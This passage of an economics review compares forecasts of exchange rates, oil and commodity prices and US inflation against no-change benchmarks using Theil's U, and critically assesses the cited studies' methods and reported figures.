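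The best evidence at 12 months comes from Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek, who tested nine nominal effective exchange rates with a five-year half-life. U was below 1 for seven of them, ranging from 0.95 to 0.99 at 12 months and from 0.90 to 0.96 at 24 months (again, these are square roots of the paper's ratios). The forecasts for the Canadian and Australian dollars were again less accurate than the no-change forecast.

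Forecasting relative prices as well brought no further improvement. Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek fitted an autoregression to the inflation gap between each country and the United States. At 24 months its U for relative prices was 0.58 for Japan, where inflation stayed below the American rate for decades. But it was 1.71 for Australia and 3.23 for New Zealand, because the model extrapolated past inflation gaps that then narrowed, an error avoided by assuming no change in relative prices.

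More elaborate models can also forecast relative prices poorly. Ca' Zorzi, Kolasa and Rubaszek (2017), in *Exchange rate forecasting with DSGE models*, tested a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives the economy's behaviour from the decisions of households, firms and a central bank. They applied it to Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, the euro area and the United States. At medium horizons it forecast the real exchange rate better than a random walk for three of the five and about equally well for the other two. It forecast nominal rates poorly because it did not capture how closely inflation in different countries moves together. When they combined the model's real-rate forecasts with an assumption of equal inflation at home and abroad, the nominal forecasts generally beat the random walk. A simple model in which the real rate returns to its long-run average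 at a fixed speed forecast real rates about as well as the DSGE model.

### Expert estimates of a currency's fair value

A past average is only one way to estimate the level to which a currency should return. From 2006 to 2011 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) assessed 27 currencies twice a year with three models. One estimated the equilibrium real effective exchange rate (REER) directly, and the other two calculated the exchange rate that would bring the current account or foreign debts to a sustainable level. The IMF kept the results confidential, so they couldn't have influenced the markets.

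In *Can you predict exchange rates?*, Yeşin compared these assessments with later movements in the REER. After two years, the REER had moved in the predicted direction 61 percent of the time. A true half-life model with a five-year half-life would achieve the same success ratio. On average, 18 percent of the estimated gap had closed, which corresponds to a half-life of about seven years.

When Yeşin allowed for fixed differences between countries, the figure rose to 58 percent, which implies a half-life of about 1.6 years. But she estimated those differences from the same data, so a forecaster in 2006 could not have used them. The sample also covers only a few separate two-year periods, one of which includes the 2008 financial crisis. She does not report Theil's U, so it is unclear whether the IMF's estimates would have forecast better than a simple average of past values.

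### Sparse shrinkage and machine learning

Recent research has returned to the models that Meese and Rogoff found no better than a random walk, using methods designed to limit estimation error. In *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025) let each coefficient change over time, but their method can hold a coefficient constant for long periods, or set it to exactly zero when the predictor seems useless. Setting coefficients to zero makes the model "sparse".

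One study tested seven small models of the pound–dollar rate on 200 months of data from November 2000 to June 2017. The predictors included interest rates, a Taylor rule, PPP, money supplies and the prices of oil, gold and copper. At the 12-month horizon, the sparse versions of the models, which could set coefficients to zero, had a U between 0.97 and 0.99 against a random walk without drift. The versions without that option had a U between 1.02 and 1.07.

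However, these figures are not comparable with the 12-month results above, because Fan and colleagues forecast the change in a single month, 12 months ahead, not the total change over 12 months. Their no-change RMSE is therefore almost the same at one month (0.955) as at 12 (0.961), whereas for a cumulative change it would be about 3.5 times as large at 12 months. They did not test 24 months. Few individual models beat the random walk significantly in Diebold-Mariano tests. A joint test across 84 combinations of model and horizon did find a significant difference, but all 84 concern the same currency in the same years, so they are far from independent.

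Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, applied machine learning to the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars. Their models used past exchange rates, moving averages and the month of the year to forecast the monthly average one month ahead, over 18 months from December 2024 to May 2026. Every model lost to the no-change forecast. Dividing each RMSE by that of the random walk gives a Theil's U of:

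- 1.25 for a linear regression
- 1.28 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees
- 1.42 to 1.49 for three "boosting" methods, which build trees one after another to correct earlier errors

The benchmark was also an easy one, because it carried forward the latest monthly average instead of the latest daily rate.

Two published figures could mislead readers. The "Theil U" of 0.014 for the linear regression is the RMSE divided by the typical size of the exchange rate, so it is low for the same reason as U1. The reported Diebold-Mariano statistic of 3.06 in favour of the linear regression conflicts with that model's larger RMSE.

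They did not test horizons of 12 or 24 months, but they did publish random-forest forecasts for the 14 months to July 2027. These forecasts keep the rate between 1.363 and 1.365 Canadian dollars per US dollar, so they would be nearly indistinguishable from a no-change forecast made at the same level. A later section covers neural-network forecasts of emerging-market currencies and REERs.

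## Oil and other commodity prices: futures, economic models and combined forecasts

Oil forecasters have more information than exchange-rate forecasters. Researchers have built forecasts from futures prices, government counts of the barrels in storage, and the price of gasoline, which gives some idea of what crude oil is worth to a refiner. Most oil studies publish ratios of squared errors, so the values of Theil's U below are square roots of the published figures unless otherwise noted. In studies of the real price, the no-change forecast is usually the latest monthly average.

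### The futures curve

The futures prices for successive delivery months form the futures curve, and the simplest forecast based on it is the price for the month being forecast. If oil costs $80 today and the contract for delivery in 12 months costs $76, the forecast is $76. To forecast the real price, researchers subtract expected inflation. With expected inflation of 2.5 percent, the forecast is about $74 in today's money.

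Alquist and Kilian tested futures prices as forecasts of the nominal WTI price from January 1991 to February 2007. They used end-of-month prices, which avoids the monthly-average problem. They looked no more than 12 months ahead because few traders bought contracts for later delivery. People in the oil industry told them that one trader signing a couple of longer contracts could move the price by several dollars in a day.

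The table gives their results at 12 months. The third column is the ratio of average absolute errors, which gives less weight to large misses.

| Forecast of the nominal WTI price, 12 months | Theil's U | Ratio of absolute errors | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures price | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| Regression on the gap between futures and spot prices | 1.09 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Spot price growing at the Treasury bill rate | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
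| Survey of private forecasters | 1.28 | 1.18 | 0.52 |

The third forecast comes from Harold Hotelling's 1931 theory of exhaustible resources, in which owners leave oil in the ground only if its price rises as fast as money in the bank would grow. The forecast always predicts a rise, so its success ratio of 0.58 is the share of 12-month periods in which the price rose. The futures price predicted the direction correctly less often. The survey, in which Consensus Economics averages the forecasts of about 70 to 100 companies, was correct least often.

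A futures price can differ from the price traders expect. A refiner with oil in its tanks can keep running if a shipment fails, a benefit that economists call the convenience yield and that a futures contract doesn't provide. When buyers fear a shortage, they pay more for oil they can have now, so the spot price rises relative to the futures price. In Alquist and Kilian's theoretical model, the spot price then overshoots and declines gradually. A futures price below the spot price therefore contains some information about a coming fall, but it also reflects how much buyers value having oil on hand.

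Alquist and Kilian blame the poor forecasts mainly on large swings in the gap between futures and spot prices. Judging by their figures, the average gap also seems to have mattered a great deal. The oil price 12 months later was on average $2.54 higher than the no-change forecast and $4.01 higher than the futures price. The squares of these averages differ by 9.6 and the mean squared errors by about 11.2, so most of the futures price's disadvantage came from its being too low on average while oil prices were rising. The same tendency would have helped if prices had been falling.

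Later samples are kinder to futures. The table shows U at 12 months in three studies of WTI.

| Study | Price | Forecasts for | U of futures, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alquist and Kilian | Nominal, end of month | 1991–2007 | 1.08 |
| Baumeister and Kilian (2011), in *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* | Real, monthly average | 1992–2010 | 0.97 |
| Kwas and Rubaszek | Nominal, end of month | 2000–2021 | 0.94 |

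None of the three gains or losses was statistically significant, and the studies overlap, so the evidence for a trend is weaker than it looks. But Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Futures Prices are Useful Predictors of the Spot Price of Crude Oil*, reached a similar conclusion with a longer sample and horizons of several years. They found that longer-dated futures have become better predictors since the mid-2000s, however the forecast is built. They also found that a curve built from end-of-month futures prices beats one built from monthly averages, for the same reason that the last daily price beats the monthly average as a no-change forecast. Using end-of-month prices helps mostly at short horizons, so the better record of futures at 12 and 24 months must come mainly from changes in the market or in the sample.

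### Vector autoregressions of the oil market

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a set of regressions in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Lutz Kilian and Daniel Murphy developed the best-known version for oil. It has four monthly variables:

- the percentage change in world crude oil production
- an index of world economic activity, based on the cost of shipping dry bulk cargo
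- the logarithm of the real price of oil
- the change in world crude oil inventories, which researchers estimate from US data because other countries publish no monthly figures for crude

The model forecasts all four variables one month ahead, then uses those forecasts as if they were data to forecast the next month. It repeats this step until it reaches month 12 or month 24. The researcher then converts the forecast logarithm back into a price.

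In their 2011 paper, Baumeister and Kilian tested this model with data that a forecaster would have had at the time. US inventory figures arrive after a month, world production figures after three months and inventory figures for the rich countries of the OECD after six. Baumeister and Kilian filled the gaps with simple rules, such as assuming that production had grown at its past average rate.

With 12 months of lags, each of the four regressions has 49 coefficients. The first forecasts, for early 1992, used about 215 months of data, or fewer than five observations per coefficient. With 24 months of lags, there were about two observations per coefficient. Baumeister and Kilian therefore also tried shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients toward preset values. A rule set the strength of this pull using the data available at the time.

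The table gives U and the success ratio at 12 months for forecasts from January 1992 to June 2010. The ARMA model and the autoregression use only past values of the oil price. Baumeister and Kilian did not test 24-month forecasts in this paper.

| Model | U, refiners' cost of imports | U, WTI | Success ratio, refiners' cost | Success ratio, WTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, 12 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
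| VAR, 24 lags | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| VAR, 24 lags, shrinkage | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Autoregression, 24 lags, shrinkage | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| ARMA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Futures price | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The ranking of the models depends on the measure of accuracy. The VAR with 12 lags hardly reduced the size of the errors at 12 months, but it predicted the direction of the price best. The one-variable models had smaller errors but predicted the direction no better than chance.

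The VAR looked much stronger at one month, with a U of 0.87 for the refiners' cost. A similar VAR made much of its one-month gain from 2008 to 2010, when the oil price rose and then collapsed. Both that model and the no-change forecast missed the size of the swing, but the model made smaller errors because it got the direction right. Their accuracy was much closer in the calmer 16 years before.

The VAR's forecasts can differ greatly from those of other methods. In December 2010 the refiners' cost was an estimated $97. The VAR predicted $105 after one quarter and then a fall to between $75 and $83 in the second year. The futures curve implied a slow decline to $90 after two years.

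Economists also use the model for "what if" questions. Baumeister and Kilian fed in past shocks, such as the precautionary buying around the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the growth in world demand in 2007–08. Across all their scenarios, the real price two years ahead ranged from $66 to $115. Using Hamilton's estimate, an error of one standard deviation at 24 months would move a price of $97 to about $63 or $149. Ordinary forecast errors are thus larger than the effects of the events in these scenarios.

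Central banks outside the United States need forecasts of the real oil price in their own currency. In *What Central Bankers Need to Know about Forecasting Oil Prices*, Baumeister and Kilian tested several methods for Canada, Norway and the euro area, up to one year ahead. The most accurate was to forecast the real dollar price with the VAR and multiply it by the latest real exchange rate, which amounts to a no-change forecast of that rate.

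### Return of the real price to its average

High prices encourage drilling and discourage driving, so the real price of oil may eventually return to some average level. The ARMA model in the table above forecasts this return much as the half-life model does for exchange rates, but it estimates the speed of the return from the data and adjusts for its forecast error in the latest month.

A U of 0.96 at 12 months is what we would expect if half of any gap between the price and its average closed in about four years and the forecaster knew that average exactly. Part of that gain comes from the weak benchmark. Correcting for monthly averages raises U to about 0.98, which corresponds to a half-life of about eight years. The autoregressions that Kwas and Rubaszek fitted to later data gave similar results, with a U for real WTI of 0.99 at 12 months and 0.96 at 24.

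Michał Rubaszek (2021), in *Forecasting crude oil prices with DSGE models*, used a structural model for the same purpose. Such a model derives the price's return to its long-run level from the behaviour of producers and consumers, rather than estimating it from the price alone. The average RMSE ratio in that study was 0.90 for WTI, one of the lowest in the literature, but this average covers several models and horizons, so it is not the structural model's U at 12 or 24 months. The difference in accuracy between structural and simpler models may be modest, since for exchange rates a simple model with a fixed speed of return was about as accurate as a full DSGE model.

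### Raw materials, inventories and refined products

Other forecasts use a single indicator and a short formula.

One model assumes that the price of oil will follow the prices of other industrial raw materials. The forecaster takes the percentage change in an index of raw-material prices over the past h months, subtracts expected inflation, and uses the result as the forecast change in the real price of oil over the next h months. If raw materials have risen 20 percent in a year and expected inflation is 2.5 percent, the model forecasts a 17.5 percent rise in the real price of oil over the next year. In Baumeister and Kilian's 2011 tests, this worked well at three months, with a U of 0.87 for the refiners' cost. At 12 months it did worse than a no-change forecast, with a U of 1.05 for both the refiners' cost and WTI. Industrial booms tend to last for another quarter, but not reliably for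 another year.

Another uses US crude oil inventories. Companies build up stocks when they expect oil to become scarcer, so changes in stocks may reveal expectations that no survey records. The forecast is:

forecast = current real price × (1 + β × percentage change in inventories over the past h months)

The model estimates β with a regression that has no intercept. In *Are There Gains from Pooling Real-Time Oil Price Forecasts?* (Baumeister, Kilian and Lee, 2014), including this model improved the average of several forecasts only at horizons of 14 to 24 months.

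The third indicator is the product spread, the gap between the price of a refined product and the price of crude oil. Many traders believe that a wide gap signals strong demand for fuel, which will pull up the price of crude. The simplest version uses gasoline:

forecast = current real price × exp(β × [log gasoline price − log crude price] − expected inflation)

Suppose gasoline sells for $100 a barrel and crude for $80, so the logarithmic gap is 0.22. If β is 0.5 and general prices are expected to rise 5 percent over two years, the forecast for the real price is about $85. A more complex version adds heating oil and lets both coefficients vary over time, because the product in greatest demand has changed.

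*Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2013) found that, in quarterly data, a spread model whose coefficients change over time was more accurate at long horizons than any of the paper's combined forecasts, especially seven and eight quarters ahead.

However, gasoline almost always costs more than crude and the formula has no intercept, so with a positive β the model predicts a rising nominal price nearly all the time. The forecasts covered 1992 to 2012, when oil became several times more expensive, so a model that always predicted a rise would have scored well even if spreads contained no information. Baumeister and Kilian's results fit this explanation. The model's success ratios were high but often not statistically significant, and the test they used does not count predicting the same direction every time as evidence of skill.

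### Combining the forecasts

Each of these methods works at some horizons and fails at others. A forecast combination averages them, usually with equal weights. The gain from averaging can be large even when every model in the average is worse than the no-change forecast. Let c again be the typical size of a model's predicted changes relative to the actual changes, and r the correlation between the two. Suppose that n models have the same c and r, and that their predicted changes have a correlation of q with one another. The average forecast then has:

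U² = 1 − 2cr + c² × [1 + (n − 1)q] / n

If c is 0.4 and r is 0.15, each model alone has a U of 1.02. An average of five such models has a U of 0.95 if their predictions are unrelated (q = 0) and 0.99 if they are fairly similar (q = 0.5). Averaging keeps the useful part of the predictions, which is the same on average in every model, and partly cancels the errors, which differ between models. Like other forms of shrinkage, it pulls the forecast toward no change, but it reduces the noise more than the signal.

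In the 2013 paper, Baumeister and Kilian averaged six real-time forecasts for January 1992 to September 2012: the VAR, raw-material prices, futures, two product-spread models and the no-change forecast. The average beat the no-change forecast at horizons up to 18 months. At 21 and 24 months it was about as accurate, with a U of roughly 1. Dropping the no-change forecast and the simpler spread model made the average more accurate at most horizons up to 18 months and less accurate at longer ones.

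Giving more weight to models that had recently done well produced less accurate forecasts than weighting all models equally, and the results got worse as the period used to judge the models got shorter. A forecaster weighting models by their 24-month accuracy must wait 24 months for each outcome and about six more for reliable data, so the weights reflect forecasts made two and a half years ago.

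A year later, Baumeister and colleagues added the inventory model. They averaged five forecasts over the same dates and compared three strategies: the same five models at every horizon, a different subset for each horizon, and the single best model for each horizon. The table gives the lowest U each approach reached at any horizon, so it overstates their typical accuracy.

| Forecast | Lowest U, refiners' cost | Lowest U, WTI | Horizons beyond 18 months |
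|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models (2013) | 0.95 | 0.95 | About equal to no change |
| Average of five models, with inventories | 0.94 | 0.94 | Below 1 at every horizon to 24 months |
| Average of a subset chosen for each horizon | 0.84 | 0.90 | Largest gains for the refiners' cost |
| Best single model for each horizon | 0.80 | 0.84 | Largest gains |

The figures of 0.84 and 0.80 are among the best in the literature on oil, but they depend on hindsight. To choose the subsets, Baumeister and colleagues dropped each model in turn, checked whether accuracy improved over 1992 to 2012, and then scored the chosen subset on the same years. For forecasts of the refiners' cost beyond 18 months, this left only the spread model and the inventory model. A forecaster in 1992 could not have known that those two would do best. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that choosing models separately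 for each horizon reduces the measured error by construction.

Baumeister and colleagues argue against using the best single model for a different reason, its erratic accuracy. At horizons of 6 to 15 months, its U, calculated up to some dates in the sample, was as high as 1.30. The five-model average was almost always more accurate than the no-change forecast, especially after 2000. They could not say whether any of these gains was statistically significant, because they knew of no valid test for combined forecasts built from data that are later revised.

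Christoph Funk (2018), in *Forecasting the real price of oil – Time-variation and forecast combination*, reported reductions in squared error of up to 25 percent at horizons within 24 months, which corresponds to a U of 0.87. This is the best result across several models and horizons.

*Real-Time Forecast Combinations for the Oil Price* (Garratt, Vahey and Zhang, 2018) provides a better check by keeping the method and extending the data to December 2017, which brings in the price collapse of 2014–15. It also adds Brent. The results for the refiners' cost and WTI were similar to those of the 2013 paper, and the combinations worked about as well for Brent. Futures again helped at the longer horizons, though Garratt, Vahey and Zhang had to estimate the missing part of the futures curve because the available contracts do not form a continuous series at long maturities.

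Official forecasts have done worse than either the models or the no-change forecast. The EIA publishes monthly and quarterly oil price forecasts for up to two years ahead, traditionally based on its analysts' judgment. Baumeister and Kilian found that the quarterly forecasts tended to be less accurate than assuming no change, and that adding them to the combined forecast made it less accurate. During the long rise in prices that began in 2003, the EIA forecast falling prices. In the third quarter of 2008, just after oil had peaked, it predicted a quick recovery to $122 by the middle of 2009. The combined forecast predicted a sharp fall, but the actual fall was much larger.

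### Re-tests against the end-of-month price

Nearly all these studies used the latest monthly average price as the no-change forecast, which is a weaker benchmark than the end-of-month price. Benmoussa and colleagues re-estimated forecasting models with end-of-month prices as inputs. The models became far more accurate but still could not beat the end-of-month no-change forecast.

*A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* repeated Baumeister and Kilian's real-time tests with the stronger no-change benchmark, the end-of-month price. At short horizons, no model was consistently and significantly better than this benchmark. Only futures-based forecasts consistently beat it, and only at longer horizons.

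The size of the correction explains why the short-horizon results worsened so much. Measured against the end-of-month price, the one-month U of the VAR with 12 lags would rise from 0.87 to roughly 1.03 for the refiners' cost and from 0.94 to roughly 1.20 for WTI. These figures are approximate because the sample periods differ, but the VAR's one-month gain seems to disappear.

At 12 months the correction is only about 2 percent. It raises the VAR's U to about 1.01 and the ARMA model's to 0.98. The futures price still does slightly better, with a U of 0.97 for the refiners' cost and 0.98 for WTI. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 18 years.

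At 24 months, averaging produces a false gain of only about 1 percent. Correcting for it raises a U of 0.94 to 0.95 and one of 0.84 to 0.85. If the long-horizon results are misleading, something other than averaging must be the main cause, and two explanations are plausible.

From January 1992 to September 2012 there are only about ten separate 24-month periods. Under the assumptions used earlier, a single useless model would have a U of 0.95 or lower about one time in six, and 0.84 or lower about one time in fifty. A U that low is more likely by luck here, because the researchers chose from several models, tried several subsets, and included only models that earlier studies had found to beat the no-change forecast, partly on the same years of data.

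The sample is also unusual because the oil price rose in most years from 2002 to 2008, which favoured models that tended to predict increases at long horizons. This would not explain the success of futures prices, which were often below the spot price. The extension to 2017 is reassuring because it includes a large fall in the price, but it adds only two or three non-overlapping 24-month periods.

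### A meta-analysis of 21 studies

Filippidis, Filis and Magkonis (2024), in *Evaluating Oil Price Forecasts*, collected 6,089 RMSE ratios, already in the form of Theil's U, from 21 published papers. They left out working papers and machine-learning models such as neural networks.

The studies' average ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.25, and 13 of the 21 were below 1. Their median was 0.98 and their mean was 1.01. Published oil models therefore beat the no-change forecast about as often as one would expect if most had little or no skill and some had a little. Each average covers all the models and horizons in a paper, including models the researchers tested only to show that they fail.

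Filippidis and colleagues then ran regressions to see which features of a forecast go with a lower ratio. Their 12 candidate features give 4,096 possible regressions, so they averaged the results of all of them, giving more weight to those that fitted better. The table shows the features that mattered.

| Feature of the forecast | Change in Theil's U |
|---|---|
| Combined forecast, compared with an ARMA-type model | −0.083 |
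| Model that mixes daily or weekly data with monthly data (MIDAS) | −0.057 |
| Real price instead of nominal price | −0.072 |
| WTI instead of Brent | +0.049 |
| Refiners' cost instead of Brent | +0.058 |
| Each extra month of horizon | +0.003 |

By this estimate, extending the horizon from 12 to 24 months raises U by about 0.036, so a model with a U of 0.95 at 12 months would have a U of about 0.99 at 24 months. Futures prices, product spreads and structural models did no better than ARMA-type models after adjusting for the other features. Neither the end date of the sample nor the use of real-time data made a clear difference.

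The benchmark may account for much of the horizon effect. Filippidis and colleagues knew of the objection to the monthly average but kept it because most studies use it. The false gain that past monthly averages alone can produce shrinks from about 3 percent at one month to almost nothing at 12, which raises U by an average of about 0.0025 a month, close to their estimate of 0.003. Almost all of this rise comes in the first few months, so the regression is a poor guide to the difference between 12 and 24 months.

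The advantage of combined forecasts is the most robust result. It remained significant, with an estimate of −0.067, in an ordinary regression that allowed for correlation between ratios from the same study. The MIDAS effect was no longer significant in that regression. The result for real prices is even less robust, because its sign changed from −0.072 to +0.029 in a check with a different shrinkage method.

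The figure of 6,089 overstates the evidence because all the studies forecast the same few oil prices over largely the same years. Thousands of ratios therefore depend on how well a model forecast the rise to 2008, the collapse that followed and the fall of 2014–15. Including only published papers also probably favours models that beat the no-change forecast.

### Metals and farm products

Results vary more among other commodities than they do for oil. If the 24-month gains of Kwas and Rubaszek's autoregressions reflect a gradual return to a known average, they imply half-lives of about 2.3 years for wheat, 2.6 years for copper and 8 years for WTI. The difference between wheat and oil makes economic sense, because farmers can plant more after one season of high prices, whereas a new oil field can take many years to develop. Gold, which people hold mainly as an investment, showed no sign of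 returning to its average. Futures beat the no-change forecast for gold but not for copper, so a method that works for one commodity may fail for another, even in the same study and over the same years.

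## Inflation: trends, Phillips curves and surveys

Inflation forecasters, like oil forecasters, can choose between several no-change forecasts as a benchmark. The choice hardly matters for oil at 12 months, but for inflation the same model's error can be half that of one no-change forecast and only 4 percent lower than that of another.

### Last month's rate or last year's

Suppose that monthly inflation, expressed as an annual rate, is the sum of a slow trend and noise:

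π(t) = τ(t) + η(t)

τ(t) = τ(t−1) + ε(t)

The trend τ follows a random walk with small steps ε. The noise η covers events such as a jump in air fares or a sale on used cars, which affect one month's rate but not the next. The standard deviations of ε and η are σε and ση.

Nobody can forecast future trend steps or noise, so any forecast of average inflation over the next 12 months has a mean squared error of at least 4.5σε² + ση²/12, where σε² is the variance of the monthly trend steps and ση² is the variance of the monthly noise. Using last month's rate as the forecast adds ση² to this error, because that rate includes the month's noise. Using the average of the past 12 months adds only ση²/12 from noise, but it also adds 3.5σε² because the average lags behind the trend. The average is the better forecast when the standard deviation of the noise is more than about twice that of the trend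 steps.

In US data it usually is. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, cite a model that Charles Nelson and William Schwert fitted to monthly consumer prices from 1953 to 1971. Its coefficient implies that the noise was almost nine times as large as a trend step. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the errors over the next 12 months are:

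| Forecast | RMSE, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Last month's rate | 2.14 |
| Average of the past 12 months | 1.04 |
| Best possible weighting of past months | 1.00 |

A forecaster who weighted past months perfectly would have a Theil's U of 0.47 against last month's rate and 0.96 against last year's average. A U of 0.5 at 12 months in an inflation study may therefore reflect only the benefit of averaging. The rest of this section measures U against inflation over the past year unless it names another benchmark.

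### Atkeson and Ohanian's test

Last year's inflation rate became the standard benchmark because of a test of the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. A. W. Phillips found in 1958 that British wages had risen more slowly when unemployment was high. After the 1970s brought high unemployment and high inflation together, economists revised the idea. In the newer version, inflation stays constant at one particular unemployment rate, the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment). It rises when unemployment is lower and falls when unemployment is higher:

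inflation next year − inflation last year = −β × (unemployment − NAIRU) + error

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared this kind of model with the forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, describes the three versions they tested for 1984 to 1999:

- a textbook curve, with unemployment as the only predictor
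- a curve that adds earlier values of unemployment and inflation
- a curve that replaces unemployment with an index of 85 indicators of economic activity

The textbook Phillips curve, the curve with lagged values and the activity index were no more accurate than the naive forecast, and none predicted the direction of change better than a coin toss. The textbook curve did worst, with an error 88 percent larger than the naive forecast's (a U of about 1.88). The activity index had a U of at least 1.04, and the curve with lagged values roughly matched the naive forecast. Stock and Watson report in their literature survey, *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, that U ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 across 264 variants with different lags and three measures of consumer prices.

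The textbook Phillips curve failed because its slope had changed. In data for 1960 to 1983, an unemployment rate of 4 percent implied a rise in inflation of about 1 percentage point over the next year, but in data for 1984 to 1999 it implied a rise of about a quarter of a point. A forecaster who estimated the curve on the earlier data would have kept predicting large rises in inflation that did not happen.

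Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should stop searching for better Phillips-curve forecasts, but later work supports a narrower conclusion. Christopher Sims found that the naive forecast did poorly from 1979 to 1983. Jonas Fisher, Chin Te Liu and Ruilin Zhou found that Phillips curves beat it from 1977 to 1984. They also found that curves based on the activity index correctly predicted whether inflation would rise or fall 60 to 70 percent of the time.

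Todd Clark and Michael McCracken studied forecasts from 1990 to 2003, a small sample of 14 separate years. They concluded that much of the Phillips curve's poor record could have arisen by chance, even if the relationship had never changed.

### A trend with changing volatility

Stock and Watson's 2007 paper explains why the naive forecast did so well after 1984 and so badly before. They start from the trend-plus-noise model, applied to quarterly data, and let the size of both kinds of shock change over time. The logarithm of each variance follows its own random walk:

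ln σε²(t) = ln σε²(t−1) + ν(t)

and likewise for ση². Economists call this the unobserved components model with stochastic volatility, or UC-SV.

A forecaster using the model moves the trend estimate part of the way toward each new inflation figure. The move is larger when recent shocks to the trend have been large relative to temporary noise, because more of the gap between the figure and the estimate will probably last. The new trend estimate is the forecast for every later quarter.

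When inflation comes in 1 percentage point above the estimated trend, the trend estimate rises by about 0.75 points with typical values for 1970 to 1983, and by about 0.35 points with typical values for 1984 to 2004. By the end of the later period, it rises by only about 0.15 points.

This explains why last year's average works well as a forecast. When the trend estimate moves by 0.35 of each surprise, the forecast gives the latest four quarters weights of 0.35, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10, and spreads the rest over earlier quarters. A plain average gives each of the four quarters 0.25, which is close enough to produce similar forecasts. In the 1970s the best weights were about 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, so a yearly average gave far too much weight to older quarters.

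The model also shows in what sense inflation became both easier and harder to forecast. The table splits the mean squared error of the model's four-quarter forecasts of GDP price index inflation into three sources.

| Source of squared error | 1960–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the current trend | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Future steps in the trend | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| Future noise | 0.11 | 0.09 |
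| Total | 1.99 | 0.35 |
| RMSE, percentage points | 1.41 | 0.59 |

Inflation became easier to forecast because its trend moved less. That left less for a Phillips curve to predict, since it is supposed to forecast changes in the trend. A forecaster who knew every future change in the trend would have had an RMSE 0.46 times that of the trend model in the first period, but 0.79 times in the second, after 1984. Unemployment, which also became less volatile, is a very imperfect guide to those changes.

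### Theil's U from one to eight quarters ahead

Stock and Watson tested these models on data from 1970 to 2004 and reported squared errors relative to an autoregression. Dividing each figure by the one for the forecast that repeats last year's inflation rate, then taking the square root, gives the values of U below. The target is the average inflation rate over the whole horizon, again for the GDP price index.

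| Model and period | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, 1970–83 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Autoregression, 1984–2004 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment, 1970–83 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment, 1984–2004 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.46 |
| Phillips curve with factory capacity use, 1970–83 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
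| Phillips curve with factory capacity use, 1984–2004 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| UC-SV trend model, 1970–83 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| UC-SV trend model, 1984–2004 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Nearly every model beats last year's rate one quarter ahead, because a yearly average is slow to reflect recent changes in inflation. At 12 months the advantage shrinks, and after 1984 it disappears. The trend model is the only one in the table that never does much worse than the benchmark, although Stock and Watson chose its one parameter using the full sample. A simpler version, re-estimated on the latest ten years of data for each forecast, had a U of 0.90 and then 1.02 at four quarters.

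Results for the CPI are less favourable to the trend model. Its U at four quarters was 0.88 in 1970–83 but 1.17 in 1984–2004. The Nelson–Schwert model did better in the second period, with a U of 0.95, even though its coefficients were estimated on data ending in 1971. Its forecasts for that period were therefore truly out of sample, and this is one of the few cases where a small gain has lasted through decades of new data. The model would have done badly in the late 1970s, when the trend was moving far more than in the years used to estimate the model.

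The squared-error ratios at four quarters mostly have standard errors between 0.1 and 0.25, so many of their differences from 1 could be due to chance.

Stock and Watson's survey compared 192 forecasting methods on five US price indices. No single-variable model was uniformly more accurate than UC-SV. For the CPI, a rival beat UC-SV in only four of 82 comparisons across models and periods, and its RMSE was at most 5% lower. Phillips curves did better in some episodes and worse in others. They did best at forecasting the fall in inflation in the early 1980s, after unemployment had jumped.

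Stock and Watson use an example to show the problem this pattern poses for forecasters. If a forecaster learned that unemployment would rise by 2 percentage points next quarter, the average results imply that the forecaster should ignore this. Stock and Watson suspect that most practitioners would lower their inflation forecast anyway, and they think there may be good reasons to.

Models with many predictors improved on single-indicator Phillips curves, but their published gains often depend on the benchmark. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian combined 30 predictors into one common factor and reported an RMSE 0.80 times that of an autoregression at 12 months, for 1983 to 2003. In Stock and Watson's CPI results for nearly the same years, using last year's rate as the forecast gave an RMSE 0.88 times that of an autoregression. Dividing 0.80 by 0.88 gives a U of about 0.91. The remaining gain may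 partly reflect 1983, which most other studies leave out.

Estimation error matters for inflation as it does for exchange rates, where fixing the speed of return worked better than estimating it. Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, used a model in which shocks fade very slowly, at a rate controlled by a single parameter, d. Because estimates of d are unreliable in short samples, they set it to 0.5. This forecast inflation and financial volatility better than almost all the methods without long memory, including autoregressions and exponential smoothing (the forecasting rule that the trend model produces when its variances are constant). In small samples with persistent short-run movements, the gains were substantial and grew with the horizon.

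### Surveys, central banks and the path to a long-run value

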